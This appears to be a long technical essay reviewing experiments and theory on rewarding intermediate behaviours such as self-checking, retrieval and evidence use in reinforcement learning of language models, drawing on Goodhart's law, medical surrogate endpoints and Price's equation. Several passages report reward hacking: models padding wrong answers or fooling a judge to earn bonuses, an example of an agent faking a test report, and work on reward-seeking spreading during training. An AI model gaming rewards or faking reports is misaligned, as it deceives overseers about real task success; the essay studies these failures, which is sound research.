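| Gain | Good reasoning, right answers only | Five models, 3 to 14 billion |
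| No clear change | Checking before finishing | Qwen3-8B |
| No clear change | Retrieving the answer | Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO |
| Harm | Retrieving the answer | Qwen2.5-3B with PPO |
| Harm | Length, with or without gating | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Harm | Good reasoning, no outcome reward | Qwen2.5-7B |

The simple habits that produced gains have a plausible causal link to success, and in two cases there is evidence for it apart from the training result. The forced opening showed that code helped Qwen2.5-Math, and a search in the wrong format fails. Researchers could also have used the forced opening to learn that they shouldn't reward code in Llama, with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training.

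Even if a behaviour causes success, rewarding it adds little when the model already learns it from the outcome reward, as seems to have happened with retrieval. Likewise, the format reward helped most where the model hadn't yet learned the format.

The worst failures occurred when the model could earn the bonus without solving the task. It could lengthen a wrong answer indefinitely, or get a high score from the judge with a stock solution to a different problem. In a 2026 Stanford student project, a tiny network that directed a frozen language model earned bonuses for steps such as running tests. In all five training runs, the network ended up testing constantly, rarely finished, and solved none of the held-out problems.

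Some models can't produce a good version of the behaviour, so a bonus has nothing to reinforce. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on long deduction puzzles, half of them unsolvable. On one set of puzzles, outcome rewards taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time. The researchers tried many rewards for intermediate steps, including scores from an AI judge and credit for correct intermediate values, and found none effective. They give no figures for these attempts, so readers can't easily tell how close any of them came to working.

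Before training, the models had solved fewer than 1% of the solvable puzzles in that set, so they probably produced very few correct chains of steps to reward. Adding one correct worked solution to each group of runs helped much more. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then solved 99% of the solvable puzzles and still recognised 99% of the unsolvable ones.

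## Training experiments that reward correct checking or teach it by example

A reward for checking, regardless of quality, treats a good check and an empty one the same. Researchers can instead reward a model for judging its work correctly, or show it examples of good checking before reinforcement learning begins. Most of these experiments raised success, typically by half a point to four points, but better checking was not always the reason.

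### Rewarding a correct verdict

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, trained models to solve mathematics problems and judge their own solutions at the same time, using a method they call RISE. In each training step, the model solves a batch of problems, and a fixed rule scores each solution: 1 for a right answer in the required format, −0.5 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for anything else. The model then receives some of its solutions, along with the scoring rules, and predicts their scores. It earns the full reward only if its prediction is right. The default is one judging task for every eight solutions.

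The researchers compared RISE with training on solutions alone, using Qwen2.5 base models. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Problems solved, solutions only | Problems solved, RISE | Correct verdicts, solutions only | Correct verdicts, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
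| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

With RISE, the models' verdicts improved greatly, but their problem-solving scores rose by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. In the two larger models, most of that gain came from one small set of competition problems, where scores rose by about 5 points. On the two largest benchmarks, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +0.3 points across the three models, so RISE may not have improved problem solving at all.

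The table also exaggerates how much better the models became at judging. When trained on solutions alone, each model's share of correct verdicts was only slightly higher than its share of correct solutions, as we would expect if it approved nearly everything. After RISE, the smallest model solved 24.4% of problems, so it could have judged up to 76% of its solutions correctly just by rejecting them all. But it did learn some judgement. On MATH-500, where it solved more than half the problems, 75.9% of its verdicts were correct.

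Liu and colleagues varied how much practice models got at judging their own solutions, from no judging tasks to one for every solution. With more practice, the models' verdicts kept improving, but their problem-solving improved, then dipped, then improved again. Liu and colleagues also tried judging tasks built in advance from another model's solutions. The resulting models were much worse at judging their own work but solved problems about as well. Any small gain in solving therefore doesn't seem to have depended on how well the models could judge.

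The skill was more useful for choosing between answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered each question four times, weighting the answers by its own verdicts scored 1.9 points higher than a simple majority vote. The gain was 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

### Training a model only to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 instruct models only to say whether their own solutions were right, with no reward for solving the problems. Each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. The researchers compared this with equally long training in solving problems, and with alternating between the two.

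| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating | Average tokens, trained to solve | Average tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The percentages are average accuracy at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks. Models never rewarded for solving problems did about as well as models trained to solve them, and gave much shorter answers.

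This doesn't necessarily mean they checked their work more or better while solving. To judge a solution, a model often has to work out the answer again, so training it to judge also gives it practice at solving.

The models trained to solve may also have been a weak comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same instruct model without this training, under somewhat different sampling settings. Its answers to the 2024 AIME averaged about 7,000 tokens and were limited to 10,240, so some were probably cut off. The model trained to judge gave short answers, which may be part of the reason it kept up.

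A separate test by Chen and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the models learned to catch mistakes. They took a model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert errors into the early steps, and asked different models to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often than both the untrained model and the one trained to solve. Errors inserted by GPT-4.1 may be easier to notice than a model's own, but the result suggests that learning to judge carries over to ordinary problem-solving.

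In the other direction, Chen and colleagues claim that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model better at verifying solutions. Their main test tracked how well a model judged its own answers as it learned to solve problems. The smallest model got better at solving but not at judging. In a further test, the models judged solutions written by a different model. Training to solve barely changed the smallest model's accuracy on this test and lowered the middle one's from 59.8% to 55.2%. But it raised the largest one's from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached when trained to judge. The claim therefore fits the two smaller models better than the largest, and it could fail for even larger ones.

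Alternating between training to solve and training to judge beat training only to solve in all three models, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Mixing the two within every step, as RISE does, raised the smallest model's average by 0.9 points, left the middle one's unchanged and lowered the largest one's by 1.7. Any benefit from training to judge is small enough to depend on how that training is scheduled.

### Learning when a check is worth making

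A reward can also depend on whether the check was necessary. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to judge whether other agents had completed tasks on a computer or phone. The judge sees the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It lists what success requires, then either gives a verdict or sends the unresolved items to a separate agent, called the probe, which looks for evidence on the live device. The researchers trained only the judge, with these rewards:

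| Verdict | Without using the probe | After using the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge's verdict has a chance $p$ of being correct without a probe and $q$ with one. If it always reaches a valid verdict, its expected reward is

$$1.0p - 0.7(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7$$

without the probe and

$$0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

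with it. Probing is worthwhile when $q > 1.7p - 0.4$. A judge with a 60% chance of being right should probe if this would raise its chance above 62%. With an 80% chance, it should do so only if probing would raise it above 96%, and once the chance exceeds about 82%, probing is never worthwhile. An occurrence reward would encourage the judge to probe in all of these cases.

A 4-billion-parameter judge model agreed with automatic tests on 73.7% of desktop runs before training. This rose to 79.4% after it imitated a larger model's checks, and then to 82.0% after reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from imitation.

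The checks themselves clearly mattered. When Wang and colleagues prevented the trained judge from using the probe, its agreement fell to 74.1%. Some of this drop may be because the judge had learned to rely on the probe and left cases unresolved without it.

They then used the judge to reward a 4-billion-parameter agent in a separate round of training. The share of 280 tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. With an untrained judge, it rose to 45.7%, so training the judge added only four solved tasks. The agent received no reward for checking its own work, so if the trained judge helped, it did so by making the outcome reward more accurate.

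### Rewarding the use of evidence

A search can help an agent only if the agent uses what it finds. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and rewarded it for using the results. Their method, VERITAS, uses a 14-billion-parameter judge to decide whether the agent's reasoning after each search is faithful, meaning that it draws on the retrieved text and agrees with it. The faithfulness score had a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

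Average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and three repeats with different seeds gave 44.2% to 44.6%. But the different versions of the agent show no consistent relationship between faithfulness and accuracy:

| Rewards | Faithful reasoning after a search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60.8% | 43.1% |
| Correct answer and required format | 36.3% | 43.6% |
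| Correct answer, and faithfulness from the start | 76.6% | 43.3% |
| Correct answer, and faithfulness added later | 69.7% | 44.7% |

The most faithful agent was less accurate than the one that received the faithfulness reward only after the first pass through the training data. Zhou and colleagues think that introducing the reward too early keeps the agent from exploring other ways to find answers. Raising the reward's weight above 0.05 also lowered accuracy.

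The results for individual question sets make it even less clear that faithfulness caused the gain. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, faithfulness rose from 76% to 93%, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, faithfulness hardly changed, yet accuracy rose by 4.2 points. The agent rewarded for format gained 3.2 points in accuracy on the same set while becoming much less faithful. Something else in the training must have produced most of the improvement on 2WikiMultiHopQA, perhaps a change in how the agents search.

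### Comparing whole runs with a random control

Researchers can have a judge compare entire runs instead of scoring one behaviour. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* with software-repair agents based on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using a method they call Behavioral Self-Rewarding. Each agent attempted a task eight times. The same model then compared pairs of failed runs and chose the one in each pair that had made more useful progress, for example by finding the relevant code or running an informative test. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking and used it to adjust each failed run's reward by between −0.15 and +0.15, so a failed run could never earn more than a successful one.

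The bonus gives the agent something to learn from when all eight runs fail. Its effect stays small because this version of training subtracts the average reward of the other runs without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight failures, the best run gets an advantage of at most about 0.17, compared with 1 for a single success among seven failures.

On SWE-bench Verified, the 14-billion-parameter agent solved 33.2% of tasks, compared with 31.0% for an agent trained on outcomes alone. With longer training, the figures were 34.7% and 32.1%. For the 32-billion-parameter agent, they were 35.5% and 34.4%. Average accuracy also rose on the other two benchmarks tested.

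Training with rankings could beat outcome-only training even if the rankings were uninformative. When every run fails, even a random bonus changes the model, which could conceivably help, for example by disrupting a bad habit. Qwen2.5-Math did improve with random rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another 14-billion-parameter agent with random bonuses in the same range.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in three attempts |
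|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Outcome reward and random bonus | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| Outcome reward and ranking bonus | 33.2% | 46.6% |

The random bonus didn't help, so the gain probably came from information in the rankings. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain either. Ranking made training about 20% slower, but the agent trained on outcomes alone did worse after 400 steps than the one trained with rankings after 270. Some of the difference could still be due to chance, since the researchers don't report repeated training runs.

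However, the judge could see the correct fix, which the agent could not, so its rankings could favour runs that came closer to that fix as well as runs with better behaviour. The bonus may therefore have worked partly as credit for an incomplete solution.

More checking probably explains little of the gain. The rate at which agents ran tests after editing rose only from 30.1% to 31.1%. They also made 14% fewer searches and more often followed a search with a relevant edit. Ranking successful runs as well, with criteria that included verifying the result, gave no further improvement. In early trials, scoring each run separately against a list of good and bad behaviours produced no clear gain.

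### Giving the model good habits before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a habit that a model never shows. Researchers can first teach the habit by fine-tuning the model on examples, a step often called priming. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested this with verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. A small amount of priming led to significantly larger gains from reinforcement learning, including in models that had lacked these habits.

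Priming worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers. The models therefore didn't improve just by copying correct solutions, which supports the paper's conclusion that the habits are a cause of the improvement. But this doesn't show that rewarding the habits would help. After priming, the outcome reward still determines which checks become more common, whereas rewarding checks whenever they occur would encourage useless ones too.

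*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) applies priming to search agents. The researchers sampled ten runs per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept those in which an AI judge found all four habits they wanted to teach. This selection probably also favours long, thorough runs, and a model that imitates Gemini may learn other useful things from it. *SkillFactory*, which teaches habits such as checking and retrying, avoids the second problem by rearranging the model's own attempts into examples instead of using a stronger model's.

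Kang and colleagues examined what models learn from examples of reflection. They collected correct solutions in which a reasoning model had reached the right answer and then rechecked it repeatedly. They made six training sets by cutting these solutions off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth appearance of an answer, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. All six sets had the same number of tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems.

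Models trained on the longest version, whose examples were full of rechecking, were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often, and only 0.3 from correcting it during the reflection that followed.

The examples may have contained too few real corrections, since most reflections only confirmed an answer. Kang and colleagues tested this on about 6,000 problems that each had one solution that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of correcting examples from 0% to 100%.

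| Share of examples with a correction | Llama accuracy | Llama wrong answers fixed at the next try | Qwen accuracy | Qwen wrong answers fixed at the next try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points within each model, with no trend, and neither model got better at fixing wrong answers. This may be because a model that learns to imitate a correction also learns to write the mistake before it.

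Reinforcement learning also raised the accuracy of first answers much more than it raised the gain from later reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two reasoning models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the gain from reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

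Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective examples work by showing a model several ways to solve the same problem. Better checking could also have contributed, because they count everything before the first answer, including any checks of intermediate steps, as part of producing that answer. Long and colleagues found that blocking such checks lowered accuracy. The training results are therefore evidence against teaching a model to recheck a finished answer, but they don't show how much it gains from learning to check its steps as it works.

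## When rewarding a predictor of success raises success, in theory

Whether a bonus for a behaviour should raise success depends on how training makes the behaviour more common. If training made whole runs containing the behaviour more common without otherwise changing them, it would be enough for the behaviour to be associated with success. But if training only makes the agent choose the behaviour more often when it has the choice, the behaviour must itself make success more likely.

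### Making whole runs more common

For a single task, let $R$ be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $b$ be 1 if the run shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose training could multiply the probability of every run by $e^{\lambda b}$ and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the odds that a run shows the behaviour rise by a factor of about 1.65.

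This idealisation is the exact solution when training maximises how often the behaviour appears, minus a penalty of $1/\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

The success rate after reweighting is

$$J(\lambda) = \frac{E[R\,e^{\lambda b}]}{E[e^{\lambda b}]}$$

where the averages are over the original runs. Differentiating this and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$J'(0) = E[Rb] - E[R]\,E[b] = \operatorname{Cov}(b, R)$$

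So for small $\lambda$, success changes by about $\lambda$ times the covariance of the behaviour and success. If a share $p$ of runs show the behaviour and $d$ is the association on this task, the covariance equals $p(1-p)\,d$. Rewarding the behaviour would therefore raise success whenever $d$ is positive, whatever causes the association.

With several tasks, the rescaling happens separately for each one, because the model doesn't choose which tasks it gets. The overall change in success is $\lambda$ times the average within-task covariance. If a behaviour predicts success only because it is more common on easy tasks, rewarding it does not raise success.

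Developers can approximate this reweighting without training by sampling several runs, discarding those that lack the behaviour, and submitting one of the rest. This works even if the behaviour predicts success without causing it.

### Making one action more common

Training gives less control, because it changes only the model's actions, not the computer's responses. If some successful runs depended on a download that happened to work, a bonus won't make the download more reliable. A bonus on the tokens of a single turn, like the one Yao and colleagues used, gives even less control, because it directly encourages only that turn's action.

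Let $s$ stand for the state just before the agent decides whether to check, meaning everything that has happened in the run so far. Let $\pi(s)$ be the probability that it checks there. $Q_{\text{check}}(s)$ is its chance of eventually succeeding if it checks and then carries on as usual. $Q_{\text{other}}(s)$ is the same chance averaged over the actions it would otherwise take, weighted by how often it takes them. With one such decision per run, the success rate is

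$$J = E_s\big[\pi(s)\,Q_{\text{check}}(s) + (1-\pi(s))\,Q_{\text{other}}(s)\big]$$

Suppose the bonus adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the log-odds of checking in every state. The probability of checking then rises by about $\varepsilon\,\pi(s)(1-\pi(s))$, and the other actions lose probability in proportion. If nothing else about the model changes, the agent reaches the same states as before and has the same chances after each action, so

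$$\Delta J \approx \varepsilon\, E_s\big[\pi(s)(1-\pi(s))\,(Q_{\text{check}}(s) - Q_{\text{other}}(s))\big]$$

This has the same form as $\lambda\,p(1-p)\,d$, but a comparison between actions taken from the same state replaces the association. If a run has several decision points, their contributions add up as long as $\varepsilon$ is small.

The comparison also depends on which action the check replaces. Suppose an agent has one step left before it finishes, and its program has a 40% chance of being right. Looking over the file would lead it to repair one in ten faulty programs, raising its chance of success to 46%. Running the program on a difficult case would lead it to repair one in four, raising its chance to 55%. A bonus that gets the agent to look over the file therefore raises its chance of success by 6 points if it would otherwise have finished at once, but lowers it by 9 points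 if it would otherwise have run the program.

### How much of the association is usable

The two results are connected by a standard identity, the law of total covariance. For a given task with one decision point per run, it splits the covariance exactly:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(b,R) = \underbrace{E_s\big[\pi(1-\pi)(Q_{\text{check}} - Q_{\text{other}})\big]}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_s\big(\pi(s), V(s)\big)}_{\text{head start}}$$

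$V(s)$ is the agent's overall chance of success from state $s$. The head start is positive if the agent checks more often in states from which it was likely to succeed anyway. Reweighting whole runs also makes those states more common, so it benefits from both the effect and the head start, while a bonus on the checking turn benefits only from the effect.

Runs that never finish widen the gap in success rate between runs that include a check and runs that don't, because an agent that is about to run out of turns will probably neither check nor succeed.

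When the model decides on a behaviour at the start of a run, only the task comes before that decision, so on any one task the behaviour's association with success is the same as its effect. This may be part of the reason that rewarding the word "python" worked for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which presumably decided early in an answer whether to write code. By contrast, when a model checks before finishing, almost everything that determines whether the run will succeed has already happened.

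### A worked example

Suppose 40% of an agent's runs are on track when it has the chance to check its work, and the other 60% are off track. Checking doesn't affect success, but the agent does it more often in runs that are on track.

| State of the run | Share of runs | Share that check | Success rate, with or without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Off track | 60% | 30% | 10% |

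Out of 100 runs, 46 contain a check. Of these, 28 are on track and 18 are off track, so on average 18.6 succeed, or 40%. Of the 54 runs without a check, 12 are on track and 42 are off track, so on average 11.4 succeed, or 21%. The success rate is therefore 19 percentage points higher in runs with a check, and the AUC is 0.61, close to the 0.632 that Yao and colleagues measured.

The next table compares several ways of getting more checks.

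| Change | Runs on track | Runs that check | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Reweight runs with $\lambda = 0.5$ | 44.8% | 58.4% | 32.4% |
| Keep only runs that check | 60.9% | 100% | 40.4% |
| Make every run check | 40.0% | 100% | 30.0% |

The covariance here is 0.048, so the approximation gives a gain of 2.4 points from reweighting with $\lambda = 0.5$, which matches the exact calculation. The whole gain comes from the head start. Discarding the runs without a check and making every run check both lead to 100% checking, but their success rates differ by 10 points because only discarding changes the share of runs that are on track.

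The bonus also makes checking less useful for predicting failure. Before training, someone deciding which runs to review could treat a missing check as a warning, since 79% of unchecked runs failed, compared with 60% of checked ones. That information is gone once every run contains a check, and most of it disappears well before then. If training raised checking to 95% of on-track runs and 80% of off-track runs, success would still be 30%, but the AUC would fall from 0.61 to 0.54.

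### Bonuses on whole runs and shared weights

Real training falls between the two derivations. When developers add a bonus to the run's reward, as Guo and colleagues did with their language bonus, every token in the run gets some credit, including the early actions that put it on track. In the example, getting on track raises the chance of a check by 40 percentage points, so with a bonus of 0.1 it raises the expected bonus by 0.04. It also raises the expected outcome reward by 0.5, so the bonus adds only 8% to the existing incentive to get on track. The same bonus adds 0.1 to the reward for checking, which the outcome reward doesn't encourage. As the agent learns to check in every state, the 0.04 falls to zero.

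A bonus for checking is most likely to help on a task where every run fails. The outcome reward is then the same for every run and gives the agent nothing to learn from, but a bonus that on-track runs earn more often could at least push the agent in the right direction. For this to work, the agent would have to learn to get on track faster than it learns to check whether or not it is on track, and adding a command is usually much easier than solving more of the task.

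Shared weights complicate even a bonus on a single turn. A neural network has no separate setting for each state, so an update that makes a check more likely at one point changes numbers that the model uses everywhere. Let $w$ be the model's weights and $B$ the quantity that the bonus increases. If training follows the slope of $B$ in small steps, any other property $x$ of the model changes at the rate

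$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \nabla_w x \cdot \nabla_w B$$

If $x$ is the success rate, success rises when the weight changes that increase checking also increase success. For example, those changes might make the model read its instructions more carefully, so a bonus for checking would work even if the checks themselves were useless. They could equally weaken a good habit. Developers can use the single-action derivation to predict what happens without such spillover, but they can only measure the spillover by experiment.

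### Causal Goodhart

Economists and social scientists have long known versions of this problem as Goodhart's law. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four kinds. The examples in the table apply their categories to checking.

| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise | A judge scores checks with random errors, and the top-scoring checks are worse than they look |
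| Extremal | The relationship holds in the normal range but not far outside it | One check helps, but 20 use up the agent's turns |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | Agents check mainly when their program already works |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal manipulates the proxy | An agent fakes a test report to get its work accepted |

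A single bonus can have more than one of these problems. The on-track example has only the causal one, because its checks are measured without error and carry no penalty.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can push a proxy before the goal suffers. Collecting human judgements would have been expensive, so they let a grader with 6 billion parameters define the true quality of an answer. They then trained smaller graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used those as the reward for a language model. True quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller grader's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

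$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the grader. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

Noise alone would not produce this curve under the simplest assumptions. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of any gain in score that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. When the two variances are equal, that share is half, so true quality keeps rising as long as the score does. Since true quality fell in the experiment, either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

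Gao and colleagues use the length of answers to illustrate causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, a grader may learn to give credit for length, and a model trained against it will write longer answers that are no more informative. Rewarding length can also fail in the extremal way, if longer answers are better within the range of lengths in the grader's training data but not beyond it. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional kind in their measurements. A developer therefore can't tell from a disappointing curve whether to build a less noisy detector or stop rewarding the behaviour, and has to intervene on the behaviour to find out.

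A learning algorithm can also make this mistake without anyone adding a bonus. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a small simulation in which a dog decides when to go for a walk and whether to wear a coat. The dog can see a barometer, which predicts the weather, and can press a button that sets the barometer to "high". In the version without persistent weather patterns, the chance of sun is 82% when the barometer reads high on its own and 50% after the dog presses the button.

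Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. DQN learned every time to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat. A2C learned every time to wait for a genuine high reading, and earned about twice the average reward (4.15 compared with 2.05). The result was similar when high or low pressure tended to last.

Ashton's tentative explanation is that DQN learns from a store of past experience in which readings that follow a button press look the same as genuine ones, whereas A2C learns only from what happens under its current strategy. GRPO and PPO are closer to A2C in this respect. They repeatedly try the action and observe the outcome, so they can learn from an outcome reward that the action is useless. A bonus for high readings would prevent this, because it would reward the dog for pressing the button.

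### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same choice as the designer of a reward. The outcome that matters, such as survival, can take years to observe, so they would like to judge a drug by something they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint.

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in 1989. Besides predicting the true outcome, a surrogate has to account for the whole effect of the treatment on it. If $T$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment, then

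$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

In other words, once we know the surrogate, also knowing whether the patient was treated doesn't help us predict the outcome. Checking fails this test in the worked example, where the treatment is training that makes every run check. Runs with a check succeed 40% of the time without that training and 30% with it, so knowing whether a run had the training still helps us predict success.

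The criterion is hard to meet, and it applies to a surrogate paired with a particular treatment, not to the surrogate in general. It makes sense to judge behaviours the same way. Checking a program may be a good surrogate for success when the treatment is a better training set, because the better training set helps the agent write working programs and so reach the point of checking them. It may be a poor surrogate when the treatment is a bonus for checking.

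A bad surrogate can do worse than mislead researchers about the size of a benefit. Patients who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if they also have frequent extra heartbeats, and by the 1980s many doctors were prescribing drugs that suppressed these beats in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths by randomly giving patients either a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress, so the treatment was certain to do well on the surrogate.

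Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased the risk of death. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking them (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) taking a placebo.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Confounding can produce it, as when a weak heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths. The treatment may also do harm without acting through the surrogate, as the heart drugs could by triggering fatal rhythms.

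The paradox can arise even when the surrogate causes better outcomes on average, because the treatment may change it mainly in patients whom the change harms. The same could happen to an agent rewarded for checking. Suppose checks help in runs with turns to spare, but the agent already makes them there. A bonus would then add checks mainly to runs that are short of turns, where they leave the agent no time to finish. Success would fall even though the agent checked more and checks were still useful on average.

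### How outcome rewards spread behaviours that don't help

An outcome reward avoids paying for a useless behaviour directly, but it can still make one more common. The clearest way to see this is with an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in *Nature* in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait $z$ changes from one generation to the next when individuals leave different numbers of offspring $w$:

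$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance describes selection, in which a trait spreads if individuals that have it leave more offspring. The other part, called transmission, covers any tendency for offspring to differ from their parents.

To apply this to training, we can treat each run as an individual and the behaviour $b$ as its trait. Suppose an outcome reward multiplied each run's probability by $e^{\lambda R}$. The earlier derivation, with behaviour and success swapped, shows that for small $\lambda$ the behaviour would become more common by about $\lambda \operatorname{Cov}(b,R)$. Because covariance is symmetric, if reweighting runs by a behaviour would raise success, then reweighting them by success would spread the behaviour, whether or not it contributes to success.

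In the worked example, reweighting by success with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the success rate from 30% to 41.4% and the share of runs that check from 46% to 48.6%. Checking becomes more common only because more runs are on track. The agent still checks in 70% of on-track runs and 30% of off-track runs. If training eventually put every run on track, 60% would succeed and 70% would contain a check. Checking would rise along with success during training without contributing to that success.

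Biologists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. The updates for and against a useless check still cancel out from any one state, but the agent more often reaches the states where it tends to check.

Shared weights provide another route, which changes what the agent does from a given state. An outcome reward steadily reinforces decisions that affect the outcome, such as reading the error message before editing a file. If the same weights also influence checking, the agent will become more or less likely to check as well. Similarly, a useless trait can spread in a population because the gene behind it also produces a useful one.

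Researchers have started to use Price's equation for learning algorithms themselves. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a common form for natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of parameters, and the force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance with respect to each one. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the movement, the bias $\mathbf{b}$ includes effects such as momentum, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise. Only $\mathbf{f}$ reflects whether changing a parameter improves performance. A parameter with no force on it can still move because of bias or noise, or because $\mathbf{M}$ links it to a parameter with a force on it.

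*PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, uses the equation to split every training update into a selection part, which reweights sequences that the model already produces, and a transmission part, which moves the model towards new ones. The relative size of the two parts is also a warning sign of reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. A similar split could help separate reweighting from the side effects of shared weights in a language model, but biological sequences are a much simpler case than runs with dozens of turns.

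### Which behaviours spread

Safety researchers also care about this because training could spread undesirable traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test explanations they previously argued about in words. The team checked the framework against several models and training setups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task.

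One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a high score and acting on that. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, explores the idea with a toy model. It starts from the hypothesis that "a cognitive pattern that correlates with high reward will increase throughout RL". Each run either is or isn't reward-seeking, so the expected reward on one kind of task is

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

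where $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking run, $s$ is the average reward of such runs and $l$ is the average for the rest. If training follows the slope of this expression, the log-odds of reward-seeking grow in proportion to $p(1-p)(s-l)$.

The difference $s-l$ is an association, but letting training change $p$ while $s$ and $l$ stay fixed treats it as a causal effect. That is reasonable for a way of thinking that the model adopts at the start of a run and keeps to. It would be wrong for checking before finishing, where much of the difference could arise because runs that reach the check were already more likely to succeed.

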